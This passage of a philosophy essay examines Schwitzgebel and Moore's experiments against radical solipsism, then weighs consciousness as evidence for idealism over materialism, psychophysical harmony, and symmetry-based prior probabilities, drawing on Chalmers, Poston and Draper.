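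They later discovered a similar test in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* (1961). *Proof that the external world exists* (2014) quotes the passage, in which the narrator wonders whether his mind is deranged. He asks a satellite for a series of orbital figures to five decimal places and hides the printed reply in a drawer without looking at it. Then he spends an hour or more working out the figures himself. He argues that if his mind had invented the satellite's answers, they could not match his own.

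Lem's version has the advantage that the narrator of *Solaris* finished his calculations before he looked at the answers. Schwitzgebel saw the spreadsheet's answers before he did his long division, so they could have influenced him, although his two mistakes suggest that he wasn't just copying.

### Checking a forgotten list

In the second test, Alan twice read out a list of 20 three-digit numbers. Schwitzgebel recalled 7 of them, and then recognised 14 when he tried to pick the original 20 from a list of 40. In another round, with groups of three letters and a two-minute delay, he recalled 8 and recognised 18. After each round, Alan showed Schwitzgebel a list and said it was the original.

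But Schwitzgebel had forgotten most of each list, so he could not simply compare the new one with the old. If solipsism is true, nothing preserved the forgotten items. The list in front of him could then consist of the seven numbers he recalled and thirteen new ones, and he could falsely feel that nothing had changed.

To get round this, Alan had made each list using a rule, which he now revealed. The numbers were the digits of 1/2012, without the leading zeros, taken three at a time: 497, 017, 892, 644 and so on. The letters came from the most famous lines of Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, with every other letter left out, so that "I have a dream" becomes IAE, DEM. Schwitzgebel could then reason as follows.

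1. Long division shows that all twenty numbers on the list I now see follow the rule.
2. The seven numbers I remember hearing are among them.
3. Seven arbitrary numbers would hardly ever fit a rule this simple, so the list I heard probably followed the rule too.
4. If both lists followed the rule, they also agree about the thirteen numbers I forgot.
5. So something preserved the list, or the rule, while I had neither in mind.

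Step 3 depends on how many rules Alan might have used. Schwitzgebel and Moore allow for a billion, and estimate a chance of about 1 in a million that at least one would fit by luck. Their formula applies to someone who remembers the numbers in order. If order doesn't matter, the same assumptions give a chance of about 1 in 2,600 for the seven numbers and 1 in 200,000 for the eight letter groups. The chance of both is about 1 in 500 million, so luck is still a poor explanation.

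The solipsist might say that Schwitzgebel invented the rule when Alan seemed to announce it, and that this invention caused the sounds he had heard earlier. The paper calls such backward causation a desperate move. A mistake in an earlier pilot test makes it look worse. According to Schwitzgebel (2011), Alan said that the numbers in that test came from 1/1939, chosen for the year of G. E. Moore's "Proof of an External World". The result of long division matched the list for only six decimal places. On a hunch, Schwitzgebel tried 1/1938, which matched through the sixtieth. The list had therefore followed a different rule from the one Alan announced, and the solipsist has to say that Schwitzgebel invented that rule at the moment of his hunch.

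She could instead suppose that the sounds caused the later sights directly. But then the causation would have to follow alternate letters of a speech, which Schwitzgebel hadn't recognised when he heard them. Real people's minds also make odd connections, as when an advertisement brings back a loosely related memory. Schwitzgebel and Moore assume that patterns of firing neurons explain those connections, but the solipsist has no neurons.

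Using numbers also addresses an objection to using letters. The speech might not have been familiar at all, and the feeling of knowing it might have arisen on the spot. This objection is harder to make about long division without rejecting arithmetic.

### Chess

For the last test, Schwitzgebel played Alan at speed chess, with about five seconds for each move. Alan had said he was good at chess, and Schwitzgebel believed that he himself was bad. Schwitzgebel predicted that if solipsism were true, he would lose no more often than chance when he put all his conscious effort into one side. He lost 17 of 20 games, won 2, and drew 1 by stalemate (p < .001).

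A race against a fast runner would have been less useful, because a solipsist's stream of experience can contain images of fast legs without a runner. Good chess moves are harder to explain this way, because somebody or something has to work them out. Schwitzgebel could dream of losing to a master, but he remembers the moves in such dreams as vague or senseless. In the experiment, he saw particular moves that exploited weaknesses in his plans, and he understood only afterwards why they were good.

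Schwitzgebel considers whether he secretly wanted to lose. He noticed no conscious wish to lose, and an unconscious one would require an unconscious mind, which radical solipsism denies. The solipsist could also say that the chess skill was at the edge of consciousness, like the hum of a refrigerator that nobody is attending to. But people can usually notice a hum by turning their attention to it, and Schwitzgebel couldn't find his opponent's plans that way.

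### An illustrative likelihood ratio

A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if only luck were involved. Bayes's theorem requires the likelihood of the result under each hypothesis. The illustrative calculation below is not from the paper. It excludes the stalemate, leaving 19 decided games.

Suppose first that solipsism gives Schwitzgebel an even chance of winning each game. He could lose exactly 17 of the 19 games in 171 ways, each with a probability of 1 in 524,288. The likelihood of 17 losses is therefore 171/524,288, or about 0.0003.

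Suppose also that, under the external-world hypothesis, his opponent's strength is unknown and every loss rate from 0 to 100% is equally probable. Every number of losses from 0 to 19 is then equally probable, so 17 losses have a likelihood of 1/20, or 0.05, which is about 150 times their likelihood under solipsism. Someone who considered only these two hypotheses and gave solipsism a probability of 0.1 would lower it to about 0.0007. If she started at 0.9, she would lower it to about 0.06.

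This result depends mostly on the assumption of an even chance. Plain solipsism doesn't restrict who wins at chess, so a solipsist who had no idea how often she would lose could also treat every loss rate as equally probable. Her likelihood would then also be 0.05, and the ratio would be 1.

Schwitzgebel and Moore make their prediction because, if solipsism is true, nothing exists that could play better than Schwitzgebel. That is plausible, but a solipsist need not rule out a law of experience that could produce strong opposition. The table shows what happens if she assigns some of her credence in solipsism to versions with such a law, under which every loss rate is equally probable.

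| Share given to versions with such a law | Likelihood of 17 losses on solipsism | Ratio in favour of an external world |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0003 | 150 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0008 | 60 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.005 | 9 |
| All | 0.05 | 1 |

Further experiments could provide only limited evidence against solipsism. Suppose she gives 1% of her credence in solipsism to the version with the "as if" clause, which predicts every result as well as its rival does. The total ratio against solipsism can then never rise above 100, no matter how many games she loses or how many prime numbers a spreadsheet finds for her.

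### The charge that the solipsist's laws are ad hoc

Schwitzgebel and Moore expect the solipsist to add laws of this kind, and they reply that such laws are ad hoc and increasingly strained. In a revised version of the paper in *The Weirdness of the World*, Schwitzgebel argues that the solipsist can protect her view from every experiment in only two ways. She can predict nothing, in which case successful risky predictions will always favour her rivals, or she can copy the external-world hypothesis's predictions, in which case her theory adds only complexity.

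This is a reasonable complaint about solipsism as a scientific theory, but it bears only on solipsism's prior probability. A hypothesis tailored to copy a rival's predictions has a likelihood ratio of 1 against that rival. The experiments still show how peculiar the solipsist's laws must be if she wants to state them one at a time.

The charge that solipsism is complex is open to dispute. Schwitzgebel's own blog post *Is Solipsism Simple* (2012) raises the possibility that solipsism wins "hands down" if the simpler theory is the one with fewer unexplained coincidences. The solipsist's world is so small that it contains far fewer of them, even if she can't explain some things that a believer in an external world can. Solipsism with a strange law about prime numbers might still be simpler than a theory that includes a whole universe.

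### What the experiments leave open

No published paper seems to be devoted to answering the experiments. Helton (2021), in *Epistemological Solipsism as a Route to External World Skepticism*, cites them only for their definition of solipsism, but her argument bears on what Schwitzgebel can conclude about Alan. She imagines a person who lives in an ordinary physical world where everyone else is a hologram with no mental life, designed by a superintelligent AI to be perfectly convincing. Helton argues that the obvious reply, that real minds explain the evidence better, is not clearly decisive.

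A hologram of that kind could presumably win 17 games of chess. Schwitzgebel and Moore accept that a chess program could have beaten Schwitzgebel just as easily, and they conclude only tentatively that Alan exists. Moore adds that he isn't yet entitled to conclude that Schwitzgebel exists, because he won nearly every game, has met nothing better at chess than himself, and appears to be "some sort of chess-playing god". In the later version, he suggests that they switch roles for a while.

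In *Quantum mechanics refutes solipsism*, Gao (2023) offers an argument from quantum experiments and calls it "more conclusive". To the extent that the argument relies on what people observe in those experiments, the solipsist can also adopt the predictions of quantum mechanics.

Even if the experiments refute radical solipsism, they show very little about what exists beyond Schwitzgebel's experience. The authors say whatever exists there could be material or divine, an evil demon, or an unconscious part of Schwitzgebel himself. In the later version, Schwitzgebel concludes only that it can host intelligence and retain its properties for a few hours. The experiments therefore don't rule out Berkeley's idealism or a broader solipsism that includes the unconscious mind. The chess games can't help anyone choose between materialism and idealism if both predict an equally strong opponent.

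## Whether consciousness is evidence against materialism

Russell's cat and the chess games concern what experience is like. The existence of any experience at all may also be evidence, and it seems to count against materialism. Idealists and solipsists take experience as basic, while materialists start with matter and have to explain how some of it comes to feel pain or see red.

Philosophers call this the hard problem of consciousness. The "easy" problems are to explain what people can do, such as learn, tell colours apart and report what they feel. The hard problem is to explain why any of this comes with experience. The idealist Kastrup (2015), in *The Threat of Panpsychism*, complains that materialism cannot explain "even in principle" how arrangements of matter generate experience.

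If he is right, the existence of experience is more probable under solipsism and idealism than under materialism. Solipsism and idealism each entail that experience exists, so its probability under either is 1. Bare materialism doesn't, since it allows a universe with nobody in it. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability under materialism is 0.1.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of there being experience | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
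|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materialism | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Idealism | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Solipsism | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.22 |

Adding "and some matter produces experience" to materialism wouldn't change the last column, for the same reason that adding a clause about order didn't help solipsism.

### Weighing consciousness against order

This suggests that solipsism easily explains why experience exists but badly explains why it is orderly, and that the reverse is true of materialism. Someone who counts only the order will therefore underrate solipsism.

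To combine the two pieces of evidence, we multiply their probabilities under each view. Suppose materialism gives experience a probability of one in a thousand but makes it certain to be orderly if it occurs, while solipsism guarantees experience but gives an orderly stream a probability of one in a million. Together, the two facts then favour materialism by a thousand to one. If we swap the two small numbers, they favour solipsism by the same ratio. Nobody has a good estimate of either number, so we can conclude only that the two views could be closer in probability than most materialists assume.

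It also gives a solipsist a reason to become an idealist. An idealist who accepts the materialist's physics but says that its objects consist of experience seems to avoid both penalties. If consciousness is strong evidence against materialism, most of the probability that materialism loses should go to her view.

### Explanations that nobody has found yet

Materialists often reply that an explanation can be hard to find without being unlikely to exist. A physicist in 1850 who was handed a pocket calculator could not have explained how metal and plastic work out square roots. He would have been wrong to conclude that they probably can't, or that the calculator contained something besides matter. Similarly, some arrangement of matter may necessarily bring experience with it. If so, someone who fully understood that arrangement would be certain that experience occurs wherever the arrangement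 does, and the figure in the table is low partly because of our ignorance.

The comparison is imperfect because the physicist knows he is looking for a mechanism that produces the right digits, whereas a complete description of the mechanisms in a brain still seems to leave open whether its owner feels anything. But this impression might just be a quirk of how human minds represent themselves. Materialists who think so have a research programme, though it hasn't yet produced a result.

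A long failure to find a materialist explanation of experience should lower our confidence that one exists. Suppose a person is 80% confident that it does. If she thinks research so far had a 10% chance of finding it, her confidence should fall to about 78%. If she thinks the chance was 90%, her confidence should fall to about 29%. The 10% estimate seems closer to the truth, since we still understand the brain poorly and few people have worked on this problem. Kastrup makes the stronger claim that matter can't explain experience "even in principle". If that is true, it makes no difference how long anyone has been looking, but the failure of research so far can't establish this philosophical claim.

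### Whether anyone can learn from being conscious

Normally, when a person treats something as evidence, she could have observed the opposite. Nobody could observe that she has no experience, so it is doubtful whether she can raise or lower any probability on learning that she has some.

A hospital example suggests that a person can treat her own consciousness as evidence. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two surgeons will operate on a patient. With the first surgeon, 99% of patients wake up afterwards, and with the second, 1% do. A patient who wakes up should be 99% confident that she had the first surgeon. Her waking is excellent evidence even though she could never have observed herself failing to wake.

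However, this patient had probabilities before the operation, whereas nobody has had a credence in materialism before being conscious. To use consciousness as evidence, a person has to work out what she ought to have believed without knowing that she was conscious, and it isn't clear that this question has an answer.

She could instead treat the existence of experience as background knowledge and ask only what kind of experience each view predicts. Idealism and solipsism then lose the advantage they had in the table. She has to make the same choice here as in the argument about order, where taking experience for granted helped the materialist. A solipsist can't reasonably count the existence of experience as evidence against materialism and then take it for granted when she explains why her own stream of experience is orderly.

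### What the evidence is

People who count consciousness as evidence against materialism disagree about whether the evidence is the fact that we have experiences or the fact that we say and believe we have them.

The second fact is easier for a materialist to explain. Saying and believing are things brains do, at least if "believing" means being in a state that leads a person to talk and act in certain ways. If scientists could scan a philosopher's brain and predict every sentence she will ever write about consciousness, a materialist might think nothing remained to be explained, because whatever gave the philosopher any knowledge of her own experience should appear somewhere in the scientists' model. An opponent of materialism will say that the model explains why the philosopher *says* she is in pain, but not the pain itself, which is what needed explaining.

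Bayes's theorem can't settle this, because a person has to decide what the evidence is before she can use the theorem. Her decision makes an enormous difference:

- If the evidence is that creatures with brains like ours say they are conscious, materialism predicts it about as well as idealism does, and the ratio of likelihoods is close to 1.
- If the evidence is that we have experiences which no physical process could constitute, its likelihood on materialism is 0, and the argument is over before it has begun.
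- If the evidence is that we have experiences, whatever they turn out to be, its likelihood on materialism depends on whether a brain process could turn out to be an experience. This is what the two sides were arguing about in the first place.

People who disagree about evidence can often fall back on something they both accept. Here, the idealist and the materialist both accept that we say we are conscious, but limiting the evidence to that concedes the dispute to the materialist, because the idealist's case rests on experience itself. The idealist can fairly object that she is more certain of her own pain than of any theory about brains, and the materialist can just as fairly reply that she doesn't deny the pain and that the idealist has built a theory of it into the word "experience".

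The materialist's narrow choice of evidence can also undermine the usual reason for believing in physics, which is that it explains what people observe. If she doubts that anybody has observations, she needs another reason. She might say that instrument readings and written records are enough, but she would then have to explain which physical states count as records and how she came to know about them. Many materialists avoid this problem by accepting that we have experiences and denying only that they are non-physical. They then need a defensible likelihood for the third item on the list, which nobody has.

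### Whether idealism explains human minds

The table gave idealism a likelihood of 1 because a mental universe must contain some experience, but that experience doesn't have to be ours. A universe with a single cosmic mind and no people would still be entirely mental. If the evidence is that a *human being* is having experiences, the idealist also has to explain it.

Chalmers remembers a saying from graduate school that one starts as a materialist, then becomes a dualist, then a panpsychist, and ends up an idealist (he has never traced it, and suggests that he may have hallucinated it). The successes of science lead a person to materialism, and the apparent gap between physics and consciousness then leads her to dualism. She moves towards panpsychism when she notices that physics describes the structure of matter without revealing what matter is in itself, and wonders whether its inner nature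 is experience. Finally, she becomes an idealist because she sees little reason to believe in anything besides experience. Chalmers has taken the first two steps himself and flirted with the third.

Each position has its own difficulty. Materialists face the hard problem. Dualists have to say either that consciousness affects physical events, which physics seems able to explain without it, or that it has no effect on what we do. Idealists who recognise only human and animal minds leave the order in experience unexplained. Other idealists therefore start with minds much smaller or much larger than ours.

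Suppose first that each fundamental particle is a tiny subject. It is very hard to see how billions of these subjects could add up to one person. Philosophers call this the combination problem. The distances between particles are also hard to explain, because if everything is mental, some relation between the experiences of separate subjects has to play the role of distance. Chalmers considers empathy and joint attention, among other candidates, and finds none of them convincing.

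A single cosmic mind accounts for space better, because experiences within one mind are already related to each other, as the parts of a visual scene are. But the idealist then has to explain how one mind gives rise to many people. Chalmers points out that we seem able to conceive of the cosmic mind, with all its experiences, existing without any of us. Idealists raise a very similar objection to materialism when they say we can conceive of matter existing without consciousness.

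Kastrup answers with an analogy from psychiatry. In dissociative identity disorder, one person appears to have several personalities, which may lack access to each other's experiences. On Kastrup's view, as Chalmers describes it, each of us is like one of these personalities, belonging to the mind of the universe. Chalmers thinks the view that we are all the same fragmented subject is coherent and worth taking seriously. But it implies that I am having all of your experiences right now and that my introspection misses them.

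He also finds the cosmic mind oddly austere. If its experiences only mirror the structure of physics, it does little or no thinking, valuing or reasoning, and it isn't obvious why we should call it a mind. The idealist could give it a richer inner life, but she would then be assuming much more than physics requires.

Chalmers suggests one way to make something like idealism probable, by adapting Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. If intelligent beings create many simulated universes, most observers may live in simulations. Superintelligent beings might run these simulations in their own heads instead of on separate computers, and then most observers would live in universes made of someone's mental states. Those states might not be conscious, though, and might themselves depend on something physical. The argument also concerns only our universe, and the simulator's could still be material.

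He concludes that the cosmic version is the most promising form of idealism, and that idealism is not much less plausible than its main competitors. This weakens the argument from consciousness considerably. If a person thinks a cosmic mind is as unlikely to divide into human beings as matter is to produce them, human experience gives her no reason to prefer idealism to materialism. Only solipsism keeps its likelihood of 1, because it needs only my own stream of experience.

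### The dependence of minds on brains

We also know much more about consciousness than that it exists. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Atheism and Agnosticism* (2017), Paul Draper accuses some theists of "the fallacy of understated evidence", which is citing a general fact that supports their view while ignoring more specific facts about the same subject that don't.

Consciousness is one of Draper's examples. He compares theism with source physicalism, the view that the physical world came first and caused minds to exist. He accepts that consciousness is more likely to exist if theism is true. But conscious states, the integrity of a personality and the apparent unity of the self all depend very heavily on events in the brain. Given that consciousness exists, we would expect this dependence if source physicalism is true, but not if theism is. If God exists, at least one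 mind depends on nothing physical, so it would not be surprising if our minds depended less on our brains than they do. Draper concludes that it is far from clear whether the full evidence about consciousness significantly favours theism.

His argument isn't about idealism, but it extends easily to Berkeley's version because Berkeley's God is also a mind without a brain. Suppose that consciousness is ten times more likely to exist on idealism than on materialism. Suppose also that, once there are conscious people, a general anaesthetic knocking them out and a stroke changing their characters are ten times more likely on materialism than on idealism. The two factors cancel, leaving the original odds unchanged.

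An idealist such as Kastrup can answer that a brain is how a person's mind appears to somebody else. If so, a surgeon who damages a brain is interfering with the mind, so the patient's experience changes. On this view, the scalpel and the anaesthetic are also appearances of something mental, and one mental process affects another. This answer fits well with what Chalmers calls realist idealism, which also holds that brain states are mental. Such an idealist and a materialist expect a stroke to have the same effects.

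The answer works, but idealism in general doesn't imply that minds look like brains, or like anything at all, so this version gets only part of idealism's prior. The idealist also has to explain brain activity that people never notice, such as the control of breathing. If the whole brain is the appearance of something mental, much of that mental activity must belong to some other subject, or to the person without their being aware of it. An idealist who accepts so much unreported experience can't also complain that materialists are careless about the evidence of introspection.

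If solipsism is true, the solipsist has no brain, so she has to treat all this as one more pattern in her experience. Seeing an anaesthetist's mask tends to come just before a gap in that experience.

### Psychophysical harmony

Experiences also fit our behaviour well. For example, pain feels bad, and we avoid what causes it. Cutter and Crummett argue in *Psychophysical Harmony* that this fit is extremely lucky unless someone arranged it. They mean to support theism, but if their argument works, materialism has trouble explaining the kind of experience we have, as well as why we have any.

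They begin by assuming that dualism is true, that laws of nature specify which brain states go with which experiences, and that physical causes are sufficient for all our behaviour. Under other conceivable laws, the brain state that makes people pull their hands out of a fire would have felt delightful. We would then flee from pleasure and willingly inflict pain on people we love. Evolution explains why we have a brain state that makes us avoid injury, but it can't explain why that state hurts, because natural selection doesn't change the laws that connect brains with experience.

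Our reports about our experiences also match those experiences. Cutter and Crummett imagine a machine that prints words and makes noises. If it always crunches before it prints "HIGH", a common cause inside the machine is enough to explain the pattern. But if it makes a high-pitched noise before "HIGH" and a loud one before "LOUD", we also want to know why the words are true of the sounds. They think the same question arises when people correctly report that orange looks more like red than green does.

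As an illustration, they suppose that harmony is 50 times more likely on theism than on atheism, which they call a conservative estimate. Someone who initially thought theism a tenth as probable as atheism would then think it five times as probable. They also argue that, although we could not have observed a universe without observers, this doesn't undermine the evidence, because we could easily have been observers for whom pleasure and pain were the wrong way round.

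A materialist might reply that pain *is* the brain state that makes us avoid injury, so neither could exist without the other. Cutter and Crummett answer that materialism in general is only the claim that pain is some physical or functional state. Before investigating, we had no more reason to expect it to be the state that causes avoidance than one that causes approach. If there were a hundred equally probable candidates and only one was harmonious, the probability of harmony given materialism would be 0.01. A materialist could add the correct identity to the hypothesis, but that would divide its prior probability by a hundred instead.

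This is a good reply to materialists who think we discovered what pain is by investigation. It doesn't work against those who think that whatever makes a creature wince, complain and keep away is pain by definition, because their definition leaves only one candidate. Cutter and Crummett set that view aside in a footnote. Naturalism Next's *A Comprehensive Critique of the Argument from Psychophysical Harmony* (2023) includes it among the views that avoid the puzzle, and also raises an objection like Draper's about understated evidence. So the dispute over what the evidence is arises again, this time about "pain" rather than "experience".

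In *Consciousness & Coincidence*, the philosopher Adam Pautz questions whether the match between experiences and reports has to be lucky whenever a mismatch was possible. He considers a theory on which experiences are identical to certain carbon-based biological states, which also happen to do the processing that makes us talk about consciousness. A silicon machine could then presumably talk about consciousness without having experiences, but it doesn't obviously follow that we were lucky to have experiences that match our reports. Even so, Cutter and Crummett quote Pautz as finding the match between what experiences give us reason to do and what we actually do "deeply troubling". He doubts that God is the solution, and asks why the suffering in the world isn't equally good evidence for a God who loves suffering.

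Harmony supports idealism less than it might seem to. A cosmic mind with no purposes could have split into people who run from pleasure, and the bare claim that reality is mental doesn't make this less likely than the world we have. Berkeley's idealism explains harmony better, because a good and wise God has a reason to make our feelings fit our actions. Cutter and Crummett think that anyone who takes idealism seriously should find theism more attractive, partly because idealism already seems to need something like God to keep experience orderly. But a God who created matter would have the same reason to make our feelings fit our actions, so harmony raises the probability of both Berkeley's view and theistic dualism.

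Schmid, in *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, asks why the laws connecting matter with experience apply to anything. For example, a law might link pain to a certain arrangement of particles in a universe where that arrangement never occurs, and then there would be no pain, however sensible the law. Dualists need their laws to match physical states that actually occur, and materialists need the same of their principles about which physical states are experiences. Idealists don't need such a match for some kind of experience to exist, but they do need the cosmic mind to enter whatever states make a person.

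## Prior probabilities from symmetry between the hypotheses

Nobody has a good estimate of how strongly materialism predicts consciousness, or of how strongly solipsism predicts order. A person might therefore set the evidence aside and start with the priors. If she has no reason to prefer materialism, idealism or solipsism, the principle of indifference gives each a prior probability of one third.

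Miller (2018), in *The intrinsic probability of theism*, connects the principle with symmetry. If two theories are alike in the ways that matter, for instance because they are equally simple, they should be equally probable. People reason this way when they give a six a probability of 1/6 without first rolling the die, because its faces are alike. It is much harder to tell whether idealism, materialism and solipsism are alike in the ways that matter.

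### Dividing up the options

We can't get a number from the principle until we list the options, and a bad list can lead to the wrong number. Poston (2020), in *The intrinsic probability of grand explanatory theories*, gives the example of a person who is about to roll a die and lists only "one" and "not one". If she gives each a probability of 1/2, the other five faces share a probability of 1/2, because she has treated five outcomes as a single option. Poston allows equal probabilities only when the options exclude each other and cover every possibility, and when we have no reason to think any of them more likely than another.

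We know how to divide a die's outcomes because it has six faces, but idealism has no such obvious divisions. We could count it as one view or as three: Berkeley's view, the view that every particle is a tiny subject, and the view that the universe is one mind. With three kinds of idealism, there are five options instead of three, and materialism's share of the probability drops from a third to a fifth. The table shows this and other ways of dividing the options, leaving out dualism and other views.

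| How someone divides the options | Materialism | Idealism | Solipsism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three views | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Three kinds of idealism, one of each other view | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| Three kinds of idealism, three of materialism, one of solipsism | 3/7 | 3/7 | 1/7 |
| Physical or mental first, then one mind or more | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| My experience alone or something more first, then what the rest is made of | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

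Each row divides probability evenly among its options, yet solipsism's probability varies from 1/7 to 1/2. The last two rows both start from a natural question. Wolff, who classed solipsists as a kind of idealist, would presumably have favored the fourth row, while an epistemologist worried about the external world might start with the fifth. A solipsist could even count every possible stream of experience as a separate hypothesis, which would leave the other views with almost no probability. The principle doesn't rule this out, though it seems unfair.

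Huemer and Bradley use weaker versions of the principle that don't require equal probabilities for the options on every list. Applying the full principle requires an independent reason for preferring one list to another.

### A starting probability for any metaphysical idea

*Assigning probabilities to metaphysical ideas*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, tries to avoid choosing a list by including every metaphysical model that any human ever considers. It gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that one of these models is correct and divides it equally among the *n* models that are incompatible with each other, so each starts with a probability of 0.5/*n*. A reader who finds 0.5 too high or too low can replace it with another number.

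Equal priors are meant to check overconfidence. Clever people often say that no one can assign probabilities to metaphysical ideas, and then call a particular idea "really likely". If every idea starts with a probability of one in a thousand, someone who now gives a fashionable one 50% needs evidence that multiplies its odds by about a thousand, and we can ask what that evidence is.

The difficulty is estimating *n*. The author admits that estimates will differ by orders of magnitude, and ran a Twitter poll to get one. One commenter calculated that if a seventh of the people now alive have had a novel metaphysical idea, *n* is already about a billion. Materialism would then start at a probability of one in two billion. If only materialism, idealism and solipsism counted, it would start at one in six. Its prior probability therefore depends on how many ideas people have had, even though matter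 and minds are the same in both cases.

Other commenters pointed out that many of the models overlap. For example, "a divine mind made the world" and "tables are collections of ideas" are both metaphysical claims, and Berkeley believed both. We can't simply divide the 0.5 between models that can be true together, so someone has to sort them into exclusive groups, and the choice of groups brings back the problem in the table. If a philosopher adds two new versions of idealism to a list of three views, materialism falls from about 0.17 to 0.1 and idealism as a whole rises from about 0.17 to 0.3, though describing more versions of idealism shouldn't make it more probable.

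The author replied to a doubter with the example of a die in somebody else's shoebox. The owner rolls it, photographs the result and never shows anyone. A stranger can still have an opinion about the roll, though she doesn't know how many sides the die has. This fairly defends having some opinion, but the stranger's probability for a six will depend almost entirely on her guess about the number of sides.

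### Poston's three grand theories

Poston wants to use explanation to decide how we divide the options. Huemer preferred to divide the options for a trip of unknown speed and duration by speed. Poston says we could explain the speed by the duration just as well as the duration by the speed, so we have no reason to prefer either division. But he thinks theories about the origin of the universe are different, because we can sort them by what they treat as the basic explanation.

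Poston first removes theories that include an unexplained limit. If several gods made the world together, for example, nothing explains why there were exactly that many. He thinks this is so mysterious that polytheism isn't a serious contender. Three theories remain: theism, naturalism, and *axiarchism*, the view that the universe exists because it is good that it should. He gives each a prior probability of one third.

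Poston gets his list by asking whether the basic explanation is an agent's intentions and, if not, whether it is a principle of value. He says that no alternative division would give a different answer. But his own questions seem to provide such a division, since splitting the probability evenly at each question gives theism 1/2 and the other two hypotheses 1/4 each.

If there were ten plausible theories, Poston would start each at a tenth. He says it matters little whether the priors are around a third, a tenth or a hundredth, as long as they are high enough for evidence to make a difference. That is reasonable for theories that predict different things. But no evidence will ever change the odds between materialism and a solipsism tailored to match it, so their starting figures matter a great deal.

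Poston's test for unexplained limits would also count against solipsism. One person's stream of experience starts at a particular time and has a narrow field of view, and the solipsist believes in nothing that could explain either. But the test would count against many versions of materialism too. Poston rejects a single eternal universe because the strength of its nuclear forces would be a brute fact, and he prefers a naturalism on which every possibility is realised in some world. A materialist who accepts brute facts about forces has little reason to accept the test, and if she rejects it, she can't use it against the solipsist.

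### Draper's mirror-image hypotheses

Draper compares just two theories, which spares him from having to list them all. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defines *source idealism* as the view that the mental world existed before the physical world and caused it to come into existence. *Source physicalism*, which he also used in his argument about consciousness and brains, reverses the roles of the two worlds.

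Draper argues that idealism and materialism have the same *intrinsic probability*, the probability a hypothesis has because of its content alone, before any evidence. In his theory, intrinsic probability depends on modesty and coherence.

A hypothesis is modest if it claims little. "Somebody in Leeds stole the painting" is more modest than "a left-handed dentist in Leeds stole the painting", and it is more probable because there are fewer ways for it to be wrong. A hypothesis is coherent if its parts fit together well. "All emeralds are green" and "emeralds are green if somebody examines them before 2050 and blue otherwise" both specify a colour for every emerald, so neither is more modest, but the first is more coherent because it treats emeralds uniformly. Draper (2016), in *Simplicity and natural theology*, proposes that whatever is right about preferring simple explanations follows from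 a preference for coherent ones.

Source physicalism and source idealism look evenly matched by these standards. Both accept a physical world and a mental world. Each claims that one of these worlds came first and produced the other, so they are equally specific. Swapping "physical" and "mental" turns one hypothesis into the other, so neither has a more elegant formulation. Draper also finds them equally coherent and intelligible. He treats the symmetry as a good reason to think them equally probable, though other considerations could in principle outweigh it.

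Draper uses "otherism" for the possibility that source physicalism and source idealism are both false. For instance, mind and matter might have always existed side by side, or both might come from something that is neither. If a person gives otherism a probability of 0.2, the other two hypotheses share the remaining 0.8 equally, so each gets 0.4. If she gives otherism 0.9, each gets 0.05. As Miller points out, symmetry between two hypotheses that don't cover every possibility can't determine how probable either is. It shows only that they are equally probable, whatever probability she gives otherism, and so that neither can exceed 0.5.

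Because of the symmetry, splitting one side into several versions also leaves those odds unchanged. The philosopher Greg Welty had objected that an idealist who believes in God need not be a supernaturalist (Draper's name for source idealists at the time). In *Draper's Reply to Welty*, Draper (2014) answers that each side has three corresponding versions. A source physicalist can be a dualist, can identify mental things with physical things, or can deny that mental things exist. A source idealist can be a dualist, can identify physical things with mental things, as Berkeley did, or can deny that physical things exist. Anyone who counts three versions on one side therefore has to count three on the other.

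### Why Berkeley gets less than half

Draper designed the argument as part of a case against theism. In *God, evil, and the nature of light*, Draper (2017) compares his method to debates in physics, where scientists judged rival theories of light by how well they fitted the data and, at least implicitly, by their intrinsic probability. Theism is a version of source idealism which adds that a single mind existed at the start and that it was eternal, all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect. Suppose half of source idealism's probability of 0.4 goes to versions with a single mind, and a tenth of that half goes to versions in which the mind has all those perfections. Theism then gets 0.02, and source physicalism is twenty times as probable.

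Berkeley's idealism includes theism, so its probability can't be more than 0.02 either. He also claims that tables and stars are collections of ideas, which must lower the probability further unless theism guarantees that claim. So an idealist can benefit from the symmetry only if she says little about the mind she believes in.

Poston would divide source idealism's probability differently. He thinks that two finite minds, or one mind of middling power, would have unexplained limits, whereas the theist needs to posit only one being with unlimited power to act on its intentions, and its other perfections follow from that power. If he is right and theism gets nine tenths of source idealism's 0.4, it has 0.36, almost as much as source physicalism. Poston and Draper disagree about whether unlimited power is one especially natural possibility or one among a great many. In *Atheism and the Problem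 of Evil*, Draper (2025) now compares theism with a different naturalistic hypothesis, which he calls "anaxiarchism".

### Whether anyone can judge causes in advance

Source physicalism and source idealism differ only in the direction of causation. If it is easier for matter to produce minds than for minds to produce matter, the two hypotheses aren't equally probable.

Draper's answer relies on David Hume, who held that we can discover what causes what only by observation. Hume's example was Adam, who could not have worked out from water's fluidity and transparency that it would drown him. If Hume is right, nobody can tell before seeing any evidence whether matter is better at producing minds or minds at producing matter.

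Many philosophers have thought they could tell whether the mental is more likely to produce the physical or the reverse. Draper says that Welty and Alvin Plantinga, like Locke and Leibniz, can't imagine how the physical could produce the mental but can imagine the mental producing the physical. A physicalist colleague of Draper's has the opposite intuition. He thinks he sees matter producing minds in nature, and thinks it would be magic for mere thinking to bring a physical object into existence.

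Draper replies to his colleague that what we observe in nature is irrelevant to intrinsic probability, which excludes evidence. Someone who has watched an anaesthetic work may use that observation to adjust the probabilities later, but not to set the initial ones. Draper replies to the others that it is as hard to see how mind could produce matter as how matter could produce mind. If the two are distinct substances, producing either from the other seems to require making something out of nothing. If everything is physical or everything is mental, it is easier to imagine either producing the other, because the cause and the effect are the same sort of thing.

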